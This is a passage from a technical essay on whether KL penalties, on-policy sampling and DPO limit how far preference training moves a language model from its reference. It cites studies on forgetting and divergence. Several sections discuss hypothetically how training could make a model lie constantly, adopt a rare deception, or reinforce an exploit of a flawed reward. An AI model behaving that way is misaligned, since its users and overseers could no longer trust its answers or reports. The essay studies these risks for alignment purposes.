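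Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other method with quantilization's worst-case guarantee achieves more expected utility. If a strategy makes some action far more likely than the trusted distribution does, the hidden cost could lie entirely in that action. The forum post *When to use quantilization* applies this to agents that choose the single action with the best combination of reward and log-probability, and so have no such guarantee. A full KL penalty does better because it keeps choices spread out, but it can still make an action up to exp(1/β) times more likely. At a β of 0.1, that cap is about 22,000, compared with 10 for quantilization.

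Quantilizers have drawbacks too. Carey shows that their guarantee needs an upper limit on how far the explicit reward can understate an action's true value. With no limit on either that gap or hidden losses, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Carey also tried quantilizers on three altered control tasks and video games. In all three, they outperformed agents that maximized the faulty reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

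The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. The disposition described earlier consists of 20 choices, each of which the reference makes 10 percent of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer applied to the whole task can raise the probability of the full pattern from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ at most. Applied at each step, it makes the pattern certain if the chosen behavior always ranks in the top tenth. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply* similarly warns that stock trading choices that are safe on any one day can add up to something much worse when they are correlated.

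For language models, best-of-n sampling comes close to a quantilizer. An answer can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely. Training a network to behave like a quantilizer is harder, and a contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought calls it an open problem.

### Uncommon behavior and nearly impossible behavior

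Making a behavior habitual takes much less KL divergence if the behavior is merely uncommon in the reference model than if it is very unlikely. Pretraining text contains plenty of flattery, evasion and deceit. If a reference model shows one of these in 1 percent of its answers to some kind of prompt, a KL divergence of 4.6 nats on those prompts is enough for the trained model to show it every time. If such prompts are rare, the average KL divergence across all prompts will barely rise. An unfamiliar combination of 20 habits that has a probability of about 10^-20 under the reference model would take 46 nats to produce every time.

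Defenders of the cap can accept all of these numbers and argue that training that takes a behavior from 1 percent of the time to every time has only selected something that already existed. But someone who lies at every opportunity has different values, in any sense that matters to the people they deal with, from someone who lies at one opportunity in a hundred. If going from occasional to constant lying counts as a change in values, a small KL divergence can't establish that training has left a model's values alone.

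## The case that on-policy sampling anchors the model without a penalty

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just sampled from itself. A change of a few nats can turn an occasional lie into a constant one, but reinforcement learning makes that change only if the model tells the lie during training and is rewarded for it. Some researchers therefore think that the source of the training data, rather than the KL penalty, limits how far the model can change. If they are right, the limit remains when the penalty is removed, because training can still only build on what the model already does.

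### What training never samples

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning moves the model's weights in the direction

E_{y~π} [ A(y) ∇ log π(y) ]

Here ∇ log π(y) is the change in weights that makes answer y more likely, and the advantage A(y) is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Training estimates this expectation from samples, so an answer that is never sampled contributes nothing to the estimate.

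A behavior with a probability of one in a million has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in a million samples, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 is about 0.63. In 100,000 samples, the chance is under 10 percent. If the behavior doesn't appear, training doesn't directly change its probability, however large its reward would have been. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because training on a single written demonstration of the behavior immediately raises its probability.

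Sampling can restrict training much more than the KL penalty does. Suppose the starting model shows a behavior once in a million samples, and the reward is 1 for that behavior and 0 for everything else. With a β of 0.05, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective shows the behavior 99.8 percent of the time, but a training run of 100,000 samples would probably never produce it.

The restriction is only partial because all answers share the same weights, so reinforcing one behavior can make a similar, unsampled one more likely. The restriction also applies to unwanted behavior. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, training stopped suppressing swear words once the model seldom wrote them.

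### Less forgetting at equal performance

The main evidence for this view concerns forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on four tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on math problems, chemistry questions and tool use, and OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation.

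For the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They set the reward to 1 for success and 0 for failure and used no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning on math and chemistry, they used demonstrations written by other models and kept only those that reached the correct result.

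The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and forgetting. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. With reinforcement learning, new-task accuracy rose while scores on the unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting, which was worst in math.

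Reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from wrong answers, which supervised fine-tuning does not. To separate this from the effect of sampling, Shenfeld and colleagues tried two more methods on the chemistry questions. Training the model only on its own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while training it on both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. The protection therefore seems to come from on-policy sampling rather than from negative examples.

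### Forgetting and distance on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. They needed many runs, so they built a toy task from images of handwritten digits. A small network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the image, so for a picture of a 4, any of the five even digits was correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured forgetting by its later errors on those pictures.

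The best predictor of forgetting was KL(reference || tuned) on the new task, where the reference is the model before fine-tuning. A quadratic in this divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. KL(tuned || reference) explained 93 percent and total variation distance 80 percent, but no measure of change in the weights explained more than 58 percent. In the language models, where the estimates were noisier, a quadratic in KL(reference || tuned) explained 71 percent.

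In the toy task, how much supervised fine-tuning made the network forget varied with the labels. When the demonstrations labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, the network forgot a good deal. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would move the network least, and training on those caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training a network on the outputs of one that had already been through reinforcement learning worked about as well as reinforcement learning. Forgetting depended on the distribution the network ended up with, and on-policy sampling is one way to reach one close to the original.

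### How near is the nearest solution?

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why on-policy training should find solutions near the starting model. When every answer is either correct or incorrect, each policy-gradient step moves the model toward its own distribution with the incorrect answers removed, which is the closest distribution that is always correct. The process then repeats with samples from the updated model.

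This process provably converges to the fully correct model with the lowest KL(tuned || reference), even without a penalty, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The available models must form an exponential family, which neural networks generally don't, and at least one of them must be fully correct. Each round must also move the model to the best available approximation of its target, or the shortfalls across all rounds must have a finite total.

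Real training takes small gradient steps, which can lead to a different result. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact update for a simple model in which each answer has its own score. The score changes in proportion to the answer's current probability times its advantage, so among equally correct answers, the more likely one gains faster.

In this example, the model gives a prompt's two correct answers probabilities of 10 and 5 percent, and wrong answers share the remaining 85 percent. The table compares the nearest model that is 99 percent correct with the model reached by following this update in very small steps until it reaches the same accuracy.

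| | Start | Nearest solution | Small gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier correct answer | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.946 |
| Less likely correct answer | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.044 |
| Wrong answers | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL(tuned \|\| start), nats | 0 | 1.82 | 2.08 |

The gradient steps end only 0.26 nats further from the starting model than the nearest solution, but they turn odds of 2 to 1 into more than 21 to 1. The argument that training preserves the reference model's odds between equally rewarded dispositions therefore doesn't apply to training without a penalty. In this example, sampling anchors the model to the answer that was more likely at the start and nearly eliminates the alternative. Large networks may behave differently because they share weights across answers.

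Liang and colleagues use their model to explain how correct demonstrations can cause forgetting. "4" and "four" are equally good answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may prefer one, and supervised fine-tuning copies that preference. If the preference is stronger for one kind of answer than for another, copying it can shift the boundary between them, so the trained model makes mistakes on a task it had already mastered. Reinforcement learning rewards both wordings equally and, in their proof, causes no errors. The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference between wordings, so it doesn't cover the uneven odds in the table.

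### Removing the penalty

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the KL penalty or the model's own samples protect old abilities. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop in score on the other tasks, a math benchmark and two safety tests. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A larger Llama model wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning.

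| Task trained on | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

These GRPO runs had a KL penalty with a β of 0.05. When Chen and colleagues set β to zero, the balance of gains and losses stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. This is good evidence that the penalty wasn't the main cause of that balance. But with rewards of 0 and 1, a β of 0.05 lets the odds of a rewarded response grow by a factor of 485 million, so the penalty they removed can't have restrained the models much. A stronger penalty might still add protection.

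When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct answers collected from its initial version, it still forgot a lot. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass over the data greatly reduced the forgetting. The answers apparently have to come from a recent version of the model, but they don't need to be regenerated at every step.

To explain the result, Chen and colleagues simulated learning with bell curves. The target had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. They compared minimizing KL(target || model), which corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, with minimizing KL(model || target), which corresponds to reinforcement learning. When the model was a single bell curve, it forgot slightly more under reinforcement learning, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak, compared with 0.64 under supervised fine-tuning. When the model had two peaks, reinforcement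 learning moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact. Supervised fine-tuning took probability from the old peak, and the model lost 0.12 of the overlap.

The simulation doesn't explain why reinforcement learning still protects old knowledge without a penalty, though. Reinforcement learning minimizes KL(model || target) only when the penalty's weight, β, is above zero, because the penalty puts the old knowledge into the target. Chen and colleagues also found that the reinforcement learning version began to forget when they placed the new peak further from the model's spare one.

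Two other studies are consistent with parts of this account. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports no large drop in performance on image tasks after removing GRPO's KL term. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning to predict the results of their actions forgot less than supervised versions on nearly all benchmarks.

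### Counterexamples

Supervised fine-tuning may cause less forgetting than these comparisons suggest. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) revisited Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge, where Chen and colleagues had reported the worst forgetting from supervised fine-tuning. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task, gentler settings reduced accuracy by about 1 point but preserved 9 points more of the model's old abilities.

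Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training on the initial model's own answers, and found that it reduced forgetting but couldn't reach the same accuracy. The disagreement may be due to how thoroughly each group searched for good settings. This criticism applies less to *RL's Razor* because it compared the best trade-offs from many runs, although its search may also have missed gentler settings.

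On-policy training kept an advantage in one of the three main tests by Joshi and colleagues. They compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a slowly updated copy of the model, given a demonstration, corrects it token by token. Self-distillation gained 26.7 points on bar exam questions and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also worked well over a wider range of learning rates. On-policy data seem to make forgetting easier to avoid, but they aren't necessary.

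On-policy sampling is not sufficient to prevent forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, on five recent tasks in sequence. Its average score on other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 50.9 with a related method. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting, lowering the score to 44.9. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning slowed learning without consistently improving final accuracy.

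Luo and colleagues argue that the usual penalty measures divergence in the wrong place. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

B √(H · K / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and K is the average divergence per token, KL(old || new), on the old task's prompts. This is Pinsker's inequality again. A small divergence on the new task guarantees nothing about the old one unless the two tasks are similar. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the new task because nobody can list everything a large model could forget, and they say they don't know why divergence there predicts losses elsewhere.

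The prediction was also weaker in a study by Chen and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(reference || tuned) and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. After training on the initial model's answers to general-knowledge questions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks. After GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, it had a divergence of 34.9 and lost less than 1 point. Forgetting may follow divergence closely within one task, but the same divergence can come with very different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. The GRPO result also shows that on-policy training doesn't always keep a model close to where it started.

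On-policy training can make a model forget even within the training task. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked which problems a model had solved at any point during GRPO training. Late in the run, the model was failing roughly 190 of the 500 or so problems it had solved. Some of these failures may be chance, since a model that solves a problem half the time will often fail it on the next attempt.

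### When sampling lets the model travel

"Nearest solution" means little unless there are several solutions. If a prompt has one acceptable answer, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both train the model toward that answer. The nearest solution can also be far from the reference model. If only one in a million of the reference model's answers is acceptable, a model that always gives acceptable answers must be at least 13.8 nats away, and reinforcement learning will move the model that far once it finds such an answer.

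Whether training can produce a rare disposition depends on how the reward is given. The earlier disposition consists of 20 independent choices, each with a probability of 10 percent. If only the complete pattern earns a reward, it will almost certainly never appear in a sample, so training can't reinforce it. If each choice earns a little reward, training can reinforce each one separately, because each appears in a tenth of the samples. Once each choice has a probability of 99 percent, the whole pattern appears in 82 percent of answers. The model has then moved about 44 nats from the reference, with no penalty applied and no need for an improbable sample.

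Small steps can also make new behavior reachable. Suppose one answer in a thousand tries a certain approach, and one in a thousand of those goes on to exploit a flaw in the reward. At the start, the exploit is a one-in-a-million event, and 10,000 samples have a 1 percent chance of containing it. If training rewards the approach until the model always uses it, the same number of samples will contain the exploit about 10 times. Training can then reinforce the exploit, which may make something else reachable. Sampling limits each step to the model's current behavior, but that behavior changes as training goes on. (Researchers dispute how far long runs really extend what a model can do.)

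A fixed KL penalty and on-policy sampling also differ most here. The penalty measures distance from the original reference, so it grows as the model moves further away. Sampling depends only on the latest version of the model, not on where training began. It can keep a short run close to its starting point, but in a long run it rules out only paths that the model never samples or that the reward doesn't favor along the way.

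Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues started from instruction-tuned language models rather than base models, so their results concern how well later training preserves an instruction-tuned model. In the InstructGPT recipe, the earlier supervised stage was off-policy, so on-policy sampling did not limit how far that stage moved the model from the base model.

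## How much divergence preference training uses

Researchers have to measure how far preference training moves a model, because neither a KL penalty nor on-policy sampling determines this in advance. Few publications report the total divergence, and those that do use different answer lengths, prompts and reference models.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling makes a convenient yardstick because it needs no training and a short calculation gives its divergence. Take one prompt, and let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a u below some value only if all n answers do, so its density is n·u^(n−1), and its log ratio to the reference is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Over best-of-n answers, ln u averages −1/n, which gives the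 formula that Gao and colleagues used:

KL(best-of-n || reference) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 8 answers costs 1.2 nats, the best of 64 costs 3.2 and the best of 512 costs 5.2.

The calculation leaves out the chance of drawing the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one of which earns a reward. The true divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The error is tiny for long answers. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.008 nats for n = 64 and a δ of one in a million.

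### Measured totals

Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarize Reddit posts, provide the most detailed early record of this divergence. The table gives KL(tuned || reference) per summary, with the SFT model as the reference. Summaries could be up to about 48 tokens long, and the trained models usually wrote close to that limit, so the third column shows the KL divided by 48 to approximate the divergence per token. The last column gives the number of draws at which best-of-n would reach the same divergence.

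| Model size and β | Nats per summary | Nats per token | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, β = 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 15 |
| 1.3B, β = 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.08 | 120 |
| 1.3B, β = 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.20 | 33,000 |
| 1.3B, β = 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.40 | 490 million |
| 1.3B, β = 0.05 (final) | 18.0 | 0.38 | 180 million |
| 6.7B, β = 0.05 (final) | 14.0 | 0.29 | 3.3 million |

The runs at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats used the same reward model and the same reference, so the differences between them should mostly reflect β. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference with standard deviation σ, the tilted distribution has a divergence of σ²/(2β²), and halving β should quadruple the divergence. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied it by five, which is close to the prediction, but there was only one run at each setting. To study overoptimization, the researchers also trained a model to 250 nats, far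 more divergence than they would have wanted in a model they planned to use.

Anthropic's early assistant diverged further from its starting model than the summarizers did. Bai and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the divergence was typically below 100 nats per response. They capped responses at 128 tokens in most runs and 32 in some, so 100 nats would be at least about 0.8 nats per token. With their β of 0.001, the penalty for 100 nats is 0.1 units of reward. Their scores are in log odds of preference, so 0.1 units raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50 percent to 52.5 percent. They concluded that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

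In a rough comparison, Bai and colleagues judged their best models to be about as good as best-of-64 sampling, or better. They put the divergence of best-of-64 at 4.2 nats, which is ln 64 without the second term of the formula. They warn that the two sets of models came from different stages of the project. Still, the comparison fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. An "equivalent n" of 3.3 million therefore describes only distance, and the model's summaries should not be expected to match the best of 3.3 million.

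*Tulu 3* (2024) describes later open models whose last training stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. For the 70B model, the divergence stayed "well below 1" throughout this stage, probably because of a low learning rate. The sentence reporting this doesn't specify whether the figure is per answer or per token. If it is per answer, the change was slight, but if it is per token, half a nat would add up to 250 nats over a 500-token answer. The run also started from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a model to comparisons without a separate reward model.

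Some developers set a target divergence in advance. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) used PPO to train a small model to explain medical questions. The target was a divergence of 3.0 from a frozen copy of the starting model, for answers of up to 200 tokens. If that target covers a whole answer, it is slightly less than the divergence produced by best-of-64 sampling. The run may not have reached the target, because it lasted only about 175 steps with four prompts each.

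Many recent reasoning models are trained without a KL budget. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open recipe for RLVR, omits the KL term. It argues that the limit is unnecessary in this setting because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from where it started, but it doesn't quantify how far.

### Reward and the square root of divergence

Bai and colleagues observed that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence during training, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence. The pattern held for models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the lines for different models were nearly parallel when all were scored with the same reward model.

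They explained that small changes in a model's probabilities raise reward in proportion to the change but raise KL divergence in proportion to its square. Moving a behavior from 50 to 51 percent produces a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats, and moving it from 50 to 52 percent produces 0.0008. Since the straight line held for most of training, they inferred that most RLHF makes only small changes of this kind. They also conjectured that training only concentrates the model on some of its existing behavior while the line stays straight, and teaches it something new once the line bends. This conjecture bears directly on the selection argument, but they called the underlying question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined".

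The conjecture has a serious weakness. As the Bayesian account showed, if rewards are normally distributed under the reference model, the tilted distribution follows the same square-root law at any distance. At 50 nats, its average reward would be ten standard deviations above the reference model's, a level the reference model would practically never reach by chance, yet the line would still be straight. A straight line is good evidence that training behaves like reweighting, but it can't show that the reweighted behavior was ever common enough for anyone to have seen it.

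Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given divergence. Standard PPO does not reach any such limit. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* compared standard PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data with a version that adds a second penalty for moving away from the current model. The modified version earned more reward at the same divergence from the original reference. An AI judge preferred its answers to the starting model's 88 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for standard PPO.

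### What a stated β tells us

Developers report β more often than a measured divergence. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02 for InstructGPT, and human ratings were best between about 0.01 and 0.02. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives 0.01 for its two smaller chat models and 0.005 for its two larger ones. These values apply to whitened rewards, which normally have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The table shows how much a one-unit reward gap can change the odds between two answers at the optimum.

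| Model | β | One unit of reward | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer, 2020 | 0.05 | 1 in log odds of preference | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | 0.001 | 1 in log odds of preference | about 10⁴³⁴ |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 0.02 | 1 in log odds of preference | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B, 2023 | 0.01 | 1 standard deviation | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| Llama 2 34B and 70B, 2023 | 0.005 | 1 standard deviation | 7.2 × 10⁸⁶ |

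A gap of one unit in log odds is ordinary and means that people prefer the better answer 73 percent of the time. At every β in the table, the optimum would turn that mild preference into near certainty unless the reference model's odds against the answer were enormous. The exp(1/β) cap therefore did little to constrain these models. They must have stayed within tens of nats mostly because of the length of training, the learning rate and what they happened to sample. Llama 2's developers, for instance, trained for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

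β can also change during a run. *Baichuan 2* (2023), the report on a pair of Chinese open models, describes lowering it from 0.2 to 0.005 over 350 iterations. On a fixed reward scale, that multiplies the largest permitted change in log odds by 40.

The best β depends on the reward model, so comparing β across projects is risky even when the reward scales match. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank with a 13B reward model. With a 70B reward model, performance held up better and the best β was smaller. One benchmark scored highest at the smallest β tested, but GPT-4 judged that benchmark and the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences. A small β can score very well when the benchmark rewards the same qualities as the reward model.

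### The distance before preference training

Apart from any figure measured directly from a base model, these totals leave out supervised fine-tuning, and nobody can supply the missing part by adding up the stages. The divergence from the base model is

KL(tuned || base) = KL(tuned || SFT) + E_{y~tuned} [ ln( SFT(y) / base(y) ) ]

The last term averages over the tuned model's answers, so it is not the SFT model's own divergence from the base. Suppose the base model gives a certain kind of answer 1 percent of the time, the SFT model 50 percent and the tuned model 100 percent. The tuned model's divergence is then 0.7 nats from the SFT model and 4.6 nats from the base. A KL penalty with the SFT model as its reference would measure less than a sixth of the tuned model's divergence from the base.

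Researchers could calculate the total divergence between the base and final models for any model family with a public checkpoint from every stage, by scoring the final model's answers with the base model. Until they do this routinely, the relative contributions of the two stages are uncertain, and probably vary a good deal between training recipes.

The published totals are measured from different starting points. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate reference model for reinforcement learning. It made only two passes over the demonstrations, compared with 16 for the SFT model, and its training included 10 percent pretraining text, so it had probably moved less from GPT-3. Bai and colleagues had no conventional supervised stage. They wrote a prompt that drew helpful, honest and harmless behavior from the pretrained model, then trained models to predict the same next tokens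 without the prompt. Their reference was therefore close to a prompted base model, and their total of up to 100 nats is closer than the others to measuring distance from pretrained behavior.

### Where in an answer the change falls

A few tokens can account for nearly all of an answer's divergence, as in the earlier example of a model that always starts on the same plan. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a token-level analysis of RLVR, finds the important shifts at a small share of positions. The models it examines include Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained without a KL penalty on answers of up to about 8,000 tokens. The study also tried weighting tokens in training by their divergence, with one version favoring high-divergence tokens and another low-divergence ones. These are mathematical reasoning models, and the pattern may differ for manners, refusals or honesty. Where change is concentrated in a few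 tokens, a prompt that takes the model past them may leave it behaving much like the reference model.

### Why figures disagree

Almost every reported divergence is an estimate from samples. The simplest estimate, K1, is the average log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's. A common alternative, K3, averages r − 1 − ln r, where r is the reference model's probability divided by the tuned model's.

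In the three-answer example from the beginning, where the true divergence is 0.58 nats, the two estimates behave as follows.

| Sampled answer | Tuned probability | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, certainly | 0.2 | −1.10 | 0.90 |
| Yes, perhaps | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.81 |

K1 and K3 both average 0.58 nats, so both are unbiased. But a single K1 sample has a standard deviation of 1.09 nats, nearly twice the quantity it estimates, while K3's is 0.38. K1 can also be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) reduce the noise with Rao–Blackwellization, a standard statistical method. At each position in a sampled answer, the estimate averages over every token the model could have written next instead of using only the token it did write. In their sentiment-control experiments,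 this gave steadier estimates, and applying the same method to the gradient more often produced models with the best available trade-off between reward and divergence.

An accurate estimate of the divergence can still make a faulty penalty, because training uses the gradient of the divergence. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the resulting gradient depends on whether the software subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss and differentiates it directly.

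| Estimate | Placement | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but, on average, does not pull the model toward the reference. When Shah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on math problems this way, training was unstable at three of the four values of β they tried. The correct version also gave better final results on math and on science questions outside the training data.

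GRPO, the method used to train many reasoning models, normally puts K3 in the loss. The average gradient is then that of KL(reference || tuned) for each next token, instead of the usual KL(tuned || reference). As a result, β in GRPO doesn't define the usual tilted distribution, and its effect isn't directly comparable with that of the same β in the InstructGPT recipe. All four versions are biased when the samples come from an older copy of the model, as they do in training systems that generate answers and update weights at the same time.

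Sampling settings also complicate measurements of divergence. The medical study sampled at a temperature of 0.7, discarded unlikely tokens and discouraged repetition. If the software scores such samples with the model's unadjusted probabilities, the average log ratio is not a KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues drew their best-of-n samples at a temperature of 0.7, so the formula gives the distance from that sharpened version of the SFT model. For the final human evaluations, they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next token, so the 14 nats figure for their larger model doesn't describe the summaries those labelers read.

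Clipping large positive log ratios makes reported divergences too small. If a model now always does something it used to do once in a million answers, the true log ratio is 13.8, but clipping at 10 would record it as 10. Tang and colleagues show that collecting more data does not remove this error. They treat separately the error that comes from using few prompts, which sampling more answers to each prompt cannot reduce. In the earlier example where one prompt in a thousand moved by 20 nats, a test on 200 random prompts would miss all such prompts 82 percent of the time, even with perfect estimates for the prompts it includes.

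Answer length accounts for much of what remains, but it doesn't fully explain why some models end up further from the reference. In DPO runs on dialogue and summarization, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found only a weak correlation between divergence and length. With a length penalty, models trained at a β of 0.05 or 0.01 wrote answers no longer on average than those trained at 0.5, but moved further from the reference and won more comparisons.

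### What 14 nats can buy

A divergence of 14 nats is enough, by the event bound, to make a behavior certain if the reference model shows it once in 1.2 million answers. It is also enough to raise a behavior from one in 5.8 trillion answers to half of all answers. By these figures, even the modest divergence of a 2020 summarizer would allow almost any single change that people might worry about.

Training seldom puts all of its divergence into one change, though. Suppose a summary contains 40 independent choices of wording, and for each one the reference model already picks the preferred option 70 percent of the time. Making all 40 certain also takes about 14 nats. A reader might hardly notice the difference, but a model that used the same 14 nats to adopt a one-in-a-million deception would behave very differently. The total is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which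 has happened.

Sampling imposes a further limit, because the summarization runs produced only a million summaries, one per episode. A one-in-1.2-million behavior had a 57 percent chance of appearing at least once. A one-in-5.8-trillion behavior would almost certainly never have appeared unless training had first reinforced more common steps toward it.

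## Whether direct preference optimization keeps an anchor

Most of the models measured so far went through reinforcement learning, which normally includes a KL penalty and trains the model on its own samples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on a fixed set of comparisons between answers, without a KL penalty. But DPO is derived from the KL-penalized objective, so in theory it leads to the same tilted distribution.

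### From the tilted distribution to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began by turning the formula for the tilted distribution around. Instead of computing probabilities from rewards, they solved for the reward that would make a given model optimal:

r(y) = β ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) + β ln Z

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, but comparisons make it unnecessary. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, gives the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b as

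P(a beats b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A reward gap of 1 again means a 73 percent preference, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β ln Z, and subtracting one from the other removes it. Write w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one. The DPO loss for one comparison is then

loss = −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ = ln( π(w) / ρ(w) ) − ln( π(l) / ρ(l) )

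Δ measures, in nats, how far training has shifted the log odds between the two answers toward the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues call β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) the implicit reward, because a model trained with direct preference optimization also serves as its own reward model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. By the same algebra, any model that gives every answer some probability, even one with scrambled weights, is exactly the tilted distribution for its own implicit reward. The link to the penalized objective is therefore less informative than it sounds. The exp(1/β) cap on how much an answer's probability can grow assumed rewards between 0 and 1, and DPO doesn't keep the implicit reward in that range.

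### One comparison with numbers

Suppose a labeler in the earlier three-answer example prefers "No" to "Yes, certainly". Training starts with the tuned model equal to the reference, so Δ is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. After some training, the model reaches the tuned probabilities from that example.

| | "No" (preferred) | "Yes, certainly" (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.1 | 0.6 |
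| Tuned probability | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Log ratio | 1.61 | −1.10 |

Δ is now 2.71. With β at 1, the model implicitly predicts that people prefer "No" 94 percent of the time, and the loss is 0.06. With β at 0.1, the same shift gives a prediction of only 57 percent, and the loss is still 0.57. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the reference to reach the same predicted preference.

If many people compared these two answers and 88 percent chose "No", the average loss at a β of 1 would be lowest at a Δ of 2. A larger Δ would raise the average loss because 12 percent chose the other answer. The tilted distribution for rewards of 0 and 2 has the same gap, so direct preference optimization does keep an anchor in this case.

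To reduce the loss, each update moves the weights in the direction

β σ(−βΔ) [ ∇ ln π(w) − ∇ ln π(l) ]

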